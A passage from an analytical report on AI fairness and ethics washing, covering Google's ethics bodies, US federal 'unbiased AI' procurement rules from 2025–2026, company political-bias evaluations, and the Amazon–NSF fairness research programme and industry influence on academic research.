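Frimpong can't show that competition caused the problems, because he didn't compare these companies with any under less pressure. He studied Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft through public documents, and chose them because they faced strong competition and had already had public controversies. He also found less visible conflict at Microsoft than at Google or OpenAI, yet still concluded that Microsoft's oversight was at risk. His theory is hard to test because he counts both conflict and its absence as support.

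### Does Google's ethics oversight have authority?

Outsiders can sometimes find out what a company's ethics staff are allowed to do. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious*, call an ethics office symbolic if it advertises ethical values without affecting what the rest of the organisation does. They borrow a theory from 1971 according to which a department has power only if it meets three conditions:

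1. It helps the organisation cope with uncertainty, such as how a new product will affect the public.
2. The organisation can't easily replace it.
3. It is central, meaning that its work connects with that of other departments and that closing it would quickly disrupt the organisation's main business.

An office needs to meet each condition only to some degree. Biddle and colleagues turn the theory into questions that a journalist or regulator could ask. Do some projects need the office's approval? Has the office ever refused to give it? Do other departments follow its rules? Can its members criticise the company without losing their jobs? The table applies some of these questions to three bodies at Google.

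| | Outside council, 2019 | Ethical AI team under Gebru and Mitchell | DeepMind's launch review, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did products need its approval? | No | No | Yes, for new models |
| Could it refuse? | No, it could only advise | No, though it could publish criticism if managers agreed | Yes, since it approves releases |
| Would closing it have disrupted launches? | No | Apparently not | Yes, unless another body took over |
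| Was it independent of the people who make the models? | Yes | Partly, but Google could dismiss its members | No, it belongs to the laboratory that makes them |

The council clearly fails the test. The research team had expertise that was hard to replace, but Google kept launching products after the team's leaders left, so the team wasn't central. The launch review described in Google's 2026 report has the most authority of the three. Google's cloud division had a similar review in 2020, when it turned away the lending project, and turning away a customer is better evidence of authority than any published principle.

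But authority over launches doesn't guarantee fairness. Google's 2026 report focuses on AI agents and the dangers of very capable models. The areas it lists for its content policies include child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information. A launch review could stop a model that helps people build weapons but approve one that ranks women below equally qualified men. Biddle and colleagues call an office "selectively committed" if it enforces its values only when that is convenient, and they add that an office may also have real power over too few kinds of problems.

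They propose another test that doesn't depend on inside knowledge. A company that advertises its ethics office has a duty to answer serious questions about it, and a refusal is a reason to suspect ethics washing, though not proof of it. The test is reasonable, but lawyers may advise silence for the same reasons they advise against audits. Google's description of its launch review doesn't include the number of refusals or delays. The company could publish how many launches its reviewers stopped or changed because a system treated groups unequally, without revealing anything about the products.

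## Company commitments after United States politics turned in 2025

Until 2025, an American technology company could expect mostly approval for promising fair AI. Since then, the Trump administration has treated some kinds of fairness work as a reason not to buy a company's AI. This change is a rough test of motives, because a company that made its commitments for the reward should weaken or replace them when different commitments are rewarded.

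A company that keeps a fairness promise after starting to lose business over it probably meant it. Dropping the promise is weaker evidence that the company never meant it, because the company may have carried on with the work and only stopped talking about it.

### What the government asked for

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". "Truth-seeking" means that a model should answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. If a model breaks these terms and the vendor doesn't fix it, the vendor must pay for its removal.

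The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of an ideological dogma. Its definition of DEI in AI includes discrimination by race or sex, which fairness researchers also oppose, but also ideas they rely on, such as unconscious bias and intersectionality. Intersectionality is the reason *Gender Shades* reported results for darker-skinned women separately instead of only for women and for darker-skinned people. The definition also covers "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". The order's example is a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope and the Founding Fathers in pictures, but a broad reading might also cover LinkedIn's re-ranked lists of candidates. The order is unlikely to affect LinkedIn directly, since it applies only to language models that the government buys.

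In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, issued on 11 December 2025, White House budget director Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. He repeated the neutrality principle but left out the words "such as DEI". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing rules, and the guidance expires after two years unless his office extends it. Vendors must provide at least their rules on acceptable use, a document describing the model, help for users, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as one that uses pairs of political prompts. Hickok (2026) objected that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves, which was also the weakness of several hiring audits.

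The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for many agencies, first went further and then partly retreated. Its March 2026 draft of a standard contract clause again named DEI as a dogma, according to *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (Fox Rothschild, 2026). The privacy group EPIC and its partners warned that officials could use an undefined standard of neutrality to make developers serve one administration's politics. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August that Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among the companies that criticised a revised draft. The version that took effect on 19 October 2026 mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and asks for "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factually. But the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological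 content" and suspend it at any time, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

By contrast, the Pentagon sent its buyers contract templates on 20 October that were built on the original principles, and reminded them that compliance was mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). AI companies have a financial reason to meet its requirements. In July 2025, nine days before the executive order, the Pentagon had announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

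The government also changed what it asked of outside researchers. In early March 2025 NIST, the agency that tests face recognition software, sent a new agreement to the companies and universities working with its AI Safety Institute. *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It’s Science* (Smith, 2025) reports that NIST deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of these partners and told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". The previous agreement had encouraged them to look for discrimination in models' outputs. Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* describes a stronger instruction, to remove all references to the three terms from the researchers' objectives.

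In May 2026 NIST renamed this group of partners the NIST AI Consortium and set up six task groups. One has "bias" in its name, but the problems NIST lists for it are misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. None of the six has fairness between groups of people as its stated subject. NIST still publishes face recognition error rates for different groups of people.

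### What companies changed

Several companies had already changed their wording by the time Trump signed the order on language models.

| Company | Earlier commitment | In 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | Its annual report for 2023 contained a commitment to make diversity, equity and inclusion part of everything it did | It left the sentence out of its next annual report |
| Meta | It ran diversity programmes in hiring, training and purchasing | It ended them in January and promised practices that reduce bias "for all" |
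| OpenAI | Its website had a page on its commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion | It replaced the page with one called "Building dynamic teams" |
| Microsoft | "AI systems should treat all people fairly" was one of its AI principles | It kept the principle but did not publish its usual report on the diversity of its staff |

Most of these changes concern who works at the company, not how its software treats people. A diverse staff may notice faults that others would miss, but whether a company keeps its diversity programme doesn't determine whether it tests its hiring model for bias. Google is the clearest example of a company changing both kinds of commitment, because it also shortened the passage on bias in its AI principles.

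Microsoft kept its commitment on AI, but this is weak evidence of sincerity because the principle is still easy to keep. The order's supporters also say they want AI to treat all people fairly. A promise to equalise error rates between racial groups, or to report results for black women separately, would have been harder to keep.

Meta changed the most. It announced the end of its diversity programmes on 10 January 2025, ten days before Trump took office. Axios' *Read* (2025), which contains the memo to employees, interpreted the decision as a real change in the company's ethos and not just an attempt to please the new administration. In April, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced new language models and addressed political bias. It said that all leading models "historically have leaned left" on debated political and social topics, and that Meta wanted Llama to explain both sides. Llama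 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on such topics, down from 7%, according to EMARKETER's *Meta steers Llama 4 away from left-leaning answers, loosens topic restrictions*.

Experts quoted in Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) thought Meta was catering to the political right. In August 2025, Meta also settled a lawsuit with Robby Starbuck, an activist known for campaigning against corporate diversity programmes. Meta's chatbot had falsely linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Starbuck became a consultant to Meta on political bias. In a joint statement in Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*, he and the company said Meta had made "tremendous strides" in reducing such bias.

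### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in the months between the executive order and Vought's guidance. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), from 9 October, uses about 500 questions. Each of 100 topics has five versions, from an angry liberal one to an angry conservative one. A model then grades the answers from 0 to 1, where lower is better, on whether they

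- dismiss the user's view,
- amplify the user's slant,
- give political opinions as the model's own,
- cover only one side, or
- refuse to answer without good reason.

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on political bias than their predecessors, which had scored 0.107 and 0.138. Angry liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than angry conservative ones did. But the grader was also a version of GPT-5, so it could miss biases it shared with the models it graded.

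OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But most ChatGPT responses are about non-political topics such as recipes and code. If 1% of responses concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that one political response in a hundred was biased.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (13 November 2025) reports results for 1,350 pairs of opposite requests on 150 topics. A pair might ask for one essay in favour of a Democratic policy and another in favour of the Republican alternative. A model fails the pair if it writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. The last column of the table shows whether Anthropic ran the model with its system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation starts.

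| Model | Even-handedness score | With system prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | Yes |

Claude's system prompt told it to behave roughly as the test rewards, while GPT-5 had no such instruction, so the gap between them may be due more to the set-up than to the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did the grading. Anthropic checked its grades against GPT-5's, and the two agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But the two models were trained on much the same text, so they could also make the same mistakes.

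Llama 4's score of 66% is awkward for Meta, which had made political balance a selling point. Llama also refused 9% of the requests, more than any other model in the test and far above Meta's figure of under 2%, although the two companies used different questions. But the score is less certain than it looks. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders differed most on Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed answers that sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. A low score also shows only that the two sides were treated unequally, not which was treated worse, so it can't settle whether Meta had overcorrected.

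Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's post to the administration's campaign against "woke AI". Both companies plausibly had commercial motives, since agencies may now ask vendors for this kind of test. But Anthropic says it has trained its models to discuss politics fairly since early 2024, and it has published assessments of political bias since February 2025. The political turn seems to have raised the value of work Anthropic was already doing.

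### Fairness to opinions and fairness to groups

Even-handedness is arguably a form of fairness. People of every political view use chatbots, so a model that argues well for one side and badly for the other gives some users a worse product because of what they believe. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a Stanford study in which Democrats as well as Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers. Anthropic says that a model which quietly favours one view fails to respect its users' independence.

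Critics reply that companies now treat political bias, rather than discrimination, as the problem to fix. 404 Media's *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right* points out that Meta wrote about a left-leaning bias, while a large body of research has found that AI systems discriminate by race, gender and nationality. Smith argues that this kind of bias is a scientific finding and not an ideology. Other researchers made the same case in an open letter, which Tech Policy Press covered in *Researchers Defend the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI*. People of any political view can count, for example, whether software mislabels more black women than white men.

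Balance can also hurt a protected group when it gives a discredited idea equal standing. In April 2025 the gay and transgender rights organisation GLAAD reported that an answer from Llama 4 included conversion therapy, the attempt to change someone's sexual orientation, as an approach that "some individuals explore". The answer also described the practice as controversial, according to GaySonoma's *Meta AI tilts right, recommends conversion therapy* (2025). This example comes from an advocacy group and doesn't show how often Llama answered that way.

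A chatbot can be both politically even-handed and fair between groups, but passing a test of one is no evidence of the other. For example, a chatbot could write equally good essays for and against immigration, yet put people with foreign names at the bottom of the list when a recruiter asks it to rank 100 applications. Neither OpenAI's test nor Anthropic's would detect this. The charge that political even-handedness has replaced group fairness is therefore strongest against NIST, which removed the mention of fairness from an agreement while adding one of ideological bias. To support that charge against a company, a critic would have to show that it had stopped working on group bias.

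### OpenAI's public language

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, January 2026) might seem to supply that evidence for OpenAI. The researchers collected 424 articles from the company's website, dating from December 2015 to July 2025, and reviewed 180 of its research publications. They counted words belonging to 75 concepts, used software to group related phrases, and read every article and paper that contained "ethics" or a related word. The table gives some of their yearly counts for the website.

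| | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Safe, safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |

Only 16 of the 424 OpenAI articles contained any form of the word "ethics", and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most announced a new compliance chief, whose previous job title at Uber had included the word. Of the 52 articles that OpenAI had tagged "Ethics & Safety", seven mentioned ethics in the text. The word was more common in research papers, appearing in 31 of 180, and two of the three papers that used it most had co-authors from outside the company.

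Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI increasingly omits the vocabulary of ethics and that their results reveal significant ethics washing, but their counts support a more modest conclusion. OpenAI hardly ever used the word "ethics", even in its early years as a non-profit, so it had little to abandon. "Safety" was about 60 times as common as "ethics" in 2019 and about 98 times as common in 2024, but "ethics" appeared only twice in one of those years and seven times in the other, so a single extra article could change these ratios a lot. The yearly totals also rise when a company publishes more.

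The study can't show a response to the executive order either, because the articles it covers end in the month Trump signed it. To test whether OpenAI is washing, researchers would need to examine its use of the word "safety" rather than "ethics". Wilfley and colleagues did not compare what OpenAI wrote about safety with what its systems did, and they leave that comparison to future research.

### Tests of group bias in newer models

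A company can change how it talks about fairness without changing its systems, and vice versa. Kate, from the Stanford interviews, already avoided the word "fairness" with product teams. In 2025 many more people had reason to do the same, so some fairness work has probably continued under names such as "quality" or "accuracy". Companies also sometimes leave an old principle on their websites after the people who applied it have gone.

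Companies' own test results are a better guide than their principles. Anthropic published results on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) for its Claude 4 models in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-5 that August. Each BBQ question is about two people from different groups. One example describes an old man and a young man trying to book a taxi by phone, and asks which of them was bad with technology. In one version, the text doesn't reveal the answer, so the model should say it can't tell. The other version reveals the answer, and the model should give it even if it goes against the stereotype. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 did about as well as its predecessor o3 on the first version and slightly worse on the second.

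These two companies added tests of political bias in 2025 and kept their tests of group bias. But BBQ dates from 2021, and a model can learn to avoid stereotypes in short quiz questions and still treat people unequally in real tasks.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested how models including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash decide which job applicants to interview. In a simple set-up, telling the models not to discriminate removed the bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12%, with the models favouring black over white applicants and women over men. Marks works at Anthropic, so the test of Claude was not strictly independent.

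Both sides of the political argument have reason to object to this result. The administration would call it discrimination in the name of DEI, and it also fails demographic parity. Finding it required a test that compared racial groups and sexes, the kind of work that NIST removed from its list of expected skills.

### Other reasons for the changes

Legal risk explains the cuts to diversity programmes better than it explains the changes to AI. Meta's head of personnel wrote that the Supreme Court had signalled a shift in how courts would treat such programmes, according to ABA Journal's *Meta to end DEI programs, citing changing legal and policy landscape*. In 2023 the Court had ruled against race-conscious university admissions. On 21 January 2025 Trump ordered federal contractors to certify that they ran no illegal diversity programmes, so a cautious lawyer might have advised a company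 to end its programmes whatever its managers believed. But no court had told Meta to make its chatbot more balanced. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to discrimination cases that rest on unequal outcomes, which made it less risky for a company to leave a gap between groups uncorrected.

Companies began cutting AI ethics teams to save money before United States politics turned in 2025, so the turn did not cause the first cuts. Twitter, Microsoft, Meta and Google all closed or split up such teams between 2022 and early 2024, when Joe Biden was president and promising fair AI still earned praise. Closures after January 2025 may be part of the same cost cutting.

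The technology had changed as well. The older fairness measures compare how often each group gets the good result, which suits classifiers, programs that sort people into categories such as "interview" and "reject". A chatbot writes a different answer every time, and most of its answers don't decide anything about anyone. Users can also notice a slanted reply about abortion more easily than a small gap in interview rates. OpenAI's vocabulary fits this explanation, since its use of "safety" rose sixfold between 2022 and 2023, just after it released ChatGPT and well before the political turn.

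None of these explanations accounts well for Meta's remark about left-leaning models, which appeared three months after a new administration had adopted the same complaint. For the other companies, politics is one cause among several, and its influence is clearer in what they wrote about their staff than in any outside measurement of their AI.

European law might have pushed companies in the opposite direction. Under the EU's AI Act, makers of high-risk systems, including those used for hiring and lending, must check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Once the duties apply,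 vendors that sell in both the EU and the US may have to tell US agencies how they modified their models to comply, because Vought's guidance allows agencies to ask about changes made to meet another government's rules.

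## Amazon's co-funding of university fairness research

A company can also support fair AI by paying outsiders to study it. In March 2019 Amazon and the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, announced a joint programme called Fairness in Artificial Intelligence. Each promised up to $10 million over three years. Natarajan, a vice president in the unit behind Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, wrote in *Amazon and NSF collaborate to accelerate fairness in AI research* that the fairness of Amazon's systems was critical to its customers' trust.

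Amazon had promised money for research, not fairer software, so it could keep this commitment without changing any of its products. Critics therefore accused it of a slightly different kind of fairness-washing, in which it spent little to gain credit for fairness and perhaps some influence over what researchers would study.

### How the programme worked

In the first call for proposals, NSF expected to give six to nine teams a total of $7.6 million. Each team sent NSF one proposal with one budget. NSF had outside experts review the proposals and then chose the winners itself. Amazon could not see the proposals, take part in the reviews or watch them. It received only totals, such as the number of proposals and how many got each rating.

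Amazon became involved after NSF had chosen the winning teams. NSF gave Amazon the winners' names, email addresses and budgets, and NSF and Amazon told each team how they would split the cost. Each team then received an NSF grant and a separate contract or gift from Amazon.

| | What Amazon could do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Require reports, calls and on-site reviews | Researchers were not to tell Amazon anything confidential, and NSF kept its own project reports from Amazon |
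| Advice | Provide expert advice and host student interns | Only by request, and researchers could ignore the advice |
| Inventions | Use them worldwide without paying, and let others use them | Researchers could still take out patents, and NSF had the same rights |
| Software | Build it into its own products | Anyone else could do the same |

The software terms suited companies. Researchers had to release their code under permissive licences, which let a company use it in a product and keep the rest of the product's code secret. NSF and Amazon generally ruled out licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code. But researchers also had to publish all their results promptly, with a delay only for patent applications, so Amazon could not suppress a finding it disliked.

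The topics ranged from proofs that some fairness measures conflict to methods for detecting bias in systems already in use. NSF's 2021 call added design choices in speech, vision and language software as a topic. It also allowed people who worked part-time for Amazon to apply, provided they had a main job elsewhere and took part only in their role there.

### The objections in 2019

Amazon's logo appeared on the call for proposals next to NSF's. Nicholas Weber, who studied research funding at the University of Washington, wrote in posts quoted by Packt Hub that companies had sponsored federal research before, but he thought such open advertising was new. He asked why a company that made billions from unfair AI should get this advertising for a "paltry" sum. He told VentureBeat that Amazon was piggybacking on NSF's peer review and that it would be better to "just give money to the National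 Science Foundation."

Weber's suggestion would have solved another problem he raised, which was that a researcher who wanted to stay independent of Amazon, perhaps to test its products, might have to avoid the one federal programme designed for her field. Government Technology's *Amazon's Role in AI Fairness Research Raises Eyebrows*, a reprint of a Seattle Times report, also quotes Sarah Roberts of the University of California, Los Angeles, who compared the arrangement to foxes guarding a hen house. At the time, Amazon was disputing Raji and Buolamwini's test of its facial analysis software.

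Amazon also had an interest in how researchers defined fairness, since a system can pass one measure and fail another. NSF and Amazon wanted the research to produce AI systems that people would "readily" accept, though people may accept systems that don't deserve it. In its 2021 call for research, NSF wrote that the choice of a fairness measure should draw on the views of policymakers, business leaders, product developers, the justice system and others who put AI into practice or evaluate it. The list leaves out the people the systems judge, although the call also invited research on involving the public in design.

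Some of the criticism was wrong. One post quoted by Packt Hub claimed that Amazon would review applications, which the terms ruled out.

### The case for the programme

The programme's defenders cited peer review and the shortage of money for fairness research. Bill Howe, a colleague of Weber's, called the funding "really quite huge" because it was the first he knew of specifically for fairness in AI. An NSF spokesman said the agency had checked that the arrangement gave Amazon no competitive advantage.

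Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI* found no reason to think that Amazon had compromised NSF's independence. None of the grant winners Brookings contacted had concerns about the selection. However, winners are the people least likely to complain, and Brookings disclosed that NSF and Amazon were among its donors.

NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* also argued that researchers draw better conclusions when they have data on how companies build and use AI. This is true, but the programme's terms did little to provide such data. Amazon offered advice, software and computing power but did not promise internal data. By 2021 the software it offered was limited to what was already public.

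### What the money paid for

NSF made 34 awards. *Amazon–National Science Foundation Collaboration on Fairness in AI* (Wright, 2020) reported the first ten, and NSF added 11 in 2021 and 13 in 2022. The table sorts the 2021 and 2022 awards by main subject, using summaries from NSF (2021) and Amazon. Several projects could fit more than one row.

| Subject | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General theory and methods | 7 | Making a model fairer without making it less accurate |
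| Courts and public services | 4 | Explaining young offenders' risk scores |
| Health | 3 | Treating critically ill patients at risk of seizures |
| Images and faces | 3 | Removing information that could lead to discrimination from face recognition data |
| Speech, language and translation | 3 | Speech recognition for people with regional accents or disabilities |
| Hiring and education | 2 | Structural bias in choosing staff |
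| Auctions, pricing and marketing | 1 | Preventing discrimination in targeted ads |
| Audits by the public | 1 | Organising many users to find bias together |

The first ten projects were similarly varied. According to Holloway's *Tong wins NSF-Amazon award to improve AI fairness*, one team received over $1 million to make network analysis fair and explainable. University at Buffalo's *UB receives $800,000 NSF/Amazon grant to improve AI fairness in foster care* (2020) describes a system to help caseworkers who look after foster children.

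None of the 24 summaries mentions an Amazon product, but at least seven projects dealt with technology that Amazon sells or uses, including face recognition, translation and targeted advertising. One team wanted to help software handle the dialects that "bedevil today's smart speakers", according to CMKL University's *CMU Researchers Win NSF-Amazon Fairness in AI Awards* (2021). Amazon, a leading maker of smart speakers, could benefit directly from such work, as could its customers.

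This doesn't prove that researchers avoided criticising their sponsor. Most of the 2021 summaries are a single sentence, and research on general methods rarely names a product. Some projects also produced tools that could embarrass Amazon. The speech recognition team planned "black-box" tests, which need no access to a program's code, so anyone could use them on Alexa. The public audits would pool many users' experiences of an online system, which could be one of Amazon's.

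No summary addresses whether a system should exist. The project on young offenders came fairly close, because it would check whether risk scores work equally well for boys and girls and how officials use them. But part of its purpose was to help families understand the scores, since confusion could reduce their "buy-in" to the recommended treatment. One of the foster care researchers said that algorithms should never replace trained professionals' decisions, but her team was still building the tool.

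The terms of the call explain this gap even if Amazon did not interfere. Every project had to show "computational innovation" and be led by someone with expertise in computer science. NSF returned proposals unreviewed if they lacked a section on putting the research into real systems. A scholar who wanted to argue that courts should stop scoring children would have had trouble writing that section. Bietti's standard is whether people may question what their employer or sponsor requires. By that standard, the programme was restrictive even though NSF chose the winners fairly. It isn't clear how much of the call's wording came from Amazon.

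Another limit of the award lists as evidence is that NSF has no record of researchers who chose not to apply because they didn't want Amazon's money or assumed that a study of Alexa would be unwelcome. There was no general boycott, though. Henry Kautz, whose NSF division ran the programme, said in Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021) that responses had grown and topics had broadened since the first year.

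Outsiders also can't easily see how much each team received from Amazon. The 13 sums that Amazon listed for 2022 add up to about $6.3 million, although NSF (2022) put the total at up to $9.5 million. Ten of the 13 are below the call's minimum budget of $600,000. The sums are probably low because they include only NSF's share. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* says that the agency's own list of awards gives only that share. If Amazon's list does too, the company paid roughly a third of that round, not the half that most accounts of the programme suggest.

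From the programme, Amazon got good publicity, free use of the inventions and early contact with promising students, which matters if companies make fairness commitments partly to recruit researchers. In return it contributed a sum that was tiny for a company of its size and gave up control over how NSF spent it. Nobody has shown that the research made Amazon's products fairer. Brookings mentions that Amazon's cloud service adopted a fairness measure that the Oxford professor Sandra Wachter had helped develop, but doesn't connect her work with the programme. The commitment to fund research was real, but it would be fairness-washing to cite it as evidence that Alexa or Amazon's face recognition treats people equally.

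### Facebook's institute in Munich

In January 2019, two months before Amazon's announcement, Facebook promised the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million over five years for an Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence. Metzinger mentioned the gift in his op-ed on ethics washing. The university said the institute would be independent. Christoph Lütge, the university's professor of business ethics, became the director.

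German press reports from December 2019, based on the contract, made the independence look weaker. They said Facebook was paying in yearly instalments and could stop without giving a reason, and that the university needed Facebook's consent to replace Lütge.

| | Amazon and NSF | Facebook and Munich |
|---|---|---|
| Company's promise | Up to $10 million over three years | $7.5 million over five years |
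| Other main funder of the research | NSF | None at the start |
| Who chose the researchers | NSF, after outside review | The university, but Facebook had a say over any new director |
| If the company stopped paying | The team would still have its NSF grant | The institute could lose most of its budget |

An institute that needs next year's instalment from Facebook has a reason not to annoy the company, even if Facebook never asks for anything. The pymetrics auditors avoided this problem by delivering their findings after the last payment. Amazon had some of the same leverage over the teams it co-funded, because it managed its own agreements "at its own discretion", but it had not picked the researchers and was not their only funder.

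Because the Munich institute studied ethics, its researchers could ask whether anyone should build a system without having to propose a computational innovation. NSF's programme protected researchers better from their sponsor but allowed them a narrower range of questions.

### After the programme

The 2021 call was the last, and NSF now marks the programme as archived. One of its directors, Todd Leen, told Brookings that the agency was "not walking away" from the subject and that its general computer science programmes would take over the work. Brookings warned that fairness research would then have no clear budget of its own, which would make later cuts harder to notice.

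NSF made larger cuts in 2025. On 18 April it began ending grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, such as those on misinformation or on diversity, equity and inclusion. It also said it would not support research whose benefits were limited to groups defined by protected traits. By summer it had ended more than 1,500 grants in many fields.

Fairness research was vulnerable to the terminations because it compares groups by race and sex. According to press reports, "bias" was also among the words NSF staff used to flag grants for closer review. The joint programme had encouraged applicants to include plans for bringing underrepresented groups into computing, so researchers who followed NSF's advice in 2021 used language that could count against a grant four years later. Most of the programme's own grants lasted up to three years and had probably ended by then, so the terminations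 were a bigger threat to later research.

In June 2025 Judge Rita Lin ordered NSF to restore grants it had ended at the University of California. Her order did not help researchers elsewhere.

### How public cuts can make researchers depend on companies

A company's share of a field's funding can rise without the company spending another dollar. If companies provide C and public agencies provide P, the companies' share is

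C ÷ (C + P)

If a field receives $5 million from companies and $10 million from public agencies, the companies provide a third of the total. If the public money then falls to $4 million, the companies' share rises to 56%.

Researchers may then change their plans even if no company asks them to. A professor with doctoral students to pay will look at which questions the remaining sponsors invite. Companies can obviously use research on making speech recognition work for more accents, but they have much less reason to fund research on whether employers should score job interviews by machine. A project of the second kind may end when its public grant runs out. Researchers who hope for company money later may also hesitate to publish an unflattering test of a likely sponsor's product.

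Company grants are also often smaller and shorter. Amazon's *Alexa* (2022), a call for proposals on fairness that the company ran without NSF, offered one-year gifts averaging no more than $80,000, plus credit for its cloud services. The smallest budget NSF and Amazon allowed in 2021 was $600,000, or $200,000 a year if spread over three years. Researchers could spend Amazon's gifts however they chose, but someone who must apply again each year has more reason to stay on good terms with the sponsor.

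Companies may not fill the funding gap at all, since the political shift of 2025 also gave them less reason to advertise work on group fairness. Some valuable research, such as Imana and colleagues' test of Meta's ads, remains cheap, but it still requires money for researchers' salaries.

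## How industry ties affect what academics study

Academics supplied some of the best evidence in the earlier cases, including the error rates of facial analysis software and the skew in Meta's ads. But many academics who study technology companies have also worked for them, taken their money or published with their employees. A connection like this is a disclosable tie if it is recent enough that journal rules require authors to declare it. If these ties discourage researchers from asking awkward questions, a company's systems may look fair only because few people have tested them.

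### Influence without dishonesty

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies can shape research without anyone falsifying a result. The paper is mostly about social media, but much of its reasoning applies to fairness too.

A company can look for researchers whose views or methods already suit it and fund them without interfering in their work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection" and cite an example from cardiology. Drug companies funded only the scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs against irregular heartbeat were safe and effective, and many of those scientists became prominent in their field.

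An invented example shows how company grants can shift a field. Suppose 100 academics study hiring software. Half work on making it fairer, and half ask whether employers should use it at all. Each publishes one paper a year. A company that sells the software then gives grants to 20 of those working on fairness, who hire assistants and publish three papers a year each. Later, ten people from each half retire, and universities fill the 20 posts in proportion to the number of papers on each subject, so most of the posts go to people who work on making the software fairer.

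| | Making the software fairer | Questioning its use | Share on making it fairer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers a year before the grants | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Papers a year with the grants | 90 | 50 | 64% |
| Academics after the new appointments | 53 | 47 | 53% |
| Papers a year after the new appointments | 93 | 47 | 66% |

If the company kept funding 20 people and a fifth of each group retired every few years, then after ten rounds of retirements about 72% of the academics would be studying how to make the software fairer and about 80% of the papers would be on that topic, without anyone having changed their mind or written anything they didn't believe.

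Real universities don't appoint people just by counting papers, and a public funder could support the critics. The company's grants may also pay for useful work. In the example, the critics publish as many papers as before until the retirements, so at first only their share of attention falls.

Companies also control most of the data. In one Facebook project, academics waited almost two years for data, then published several papers before it emerged that the dataset lacked nearly half of the users with known political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see no sign that the omission was deliberate. They add that outsiders have usually been able to see what users post and share but not how a platform decides what to show them, so researchers end up studying the users.

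A company can also run many internal studies and publish only those that make it look good. Suppose it tests 20 repairs that do nothing, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to work by luck. The chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. The company could then publish an honest account of that one test. Bak-Coleman and colleagues mention a paper in which Facebook employees reported that banning several hate groups had reduced hate speech, but they know of no paper by the company about a measure that failed.

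The standard of proof can also vary. Meta's researchers once accepted a p-value below 0.1 as evidence that Facebook improved people's well-being. In a later experiment that Meta ran with academics, people who stayed off the platform were less likely to vote for Donald Trump. The p-value was 0.015, but it rose to 0.076 after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. The researchers did not count the result as significant, although it would have met the earlier standard. The correction was good practice, and the studies were more than a decade apart, so the difference need not reflect a wish to hide harm.

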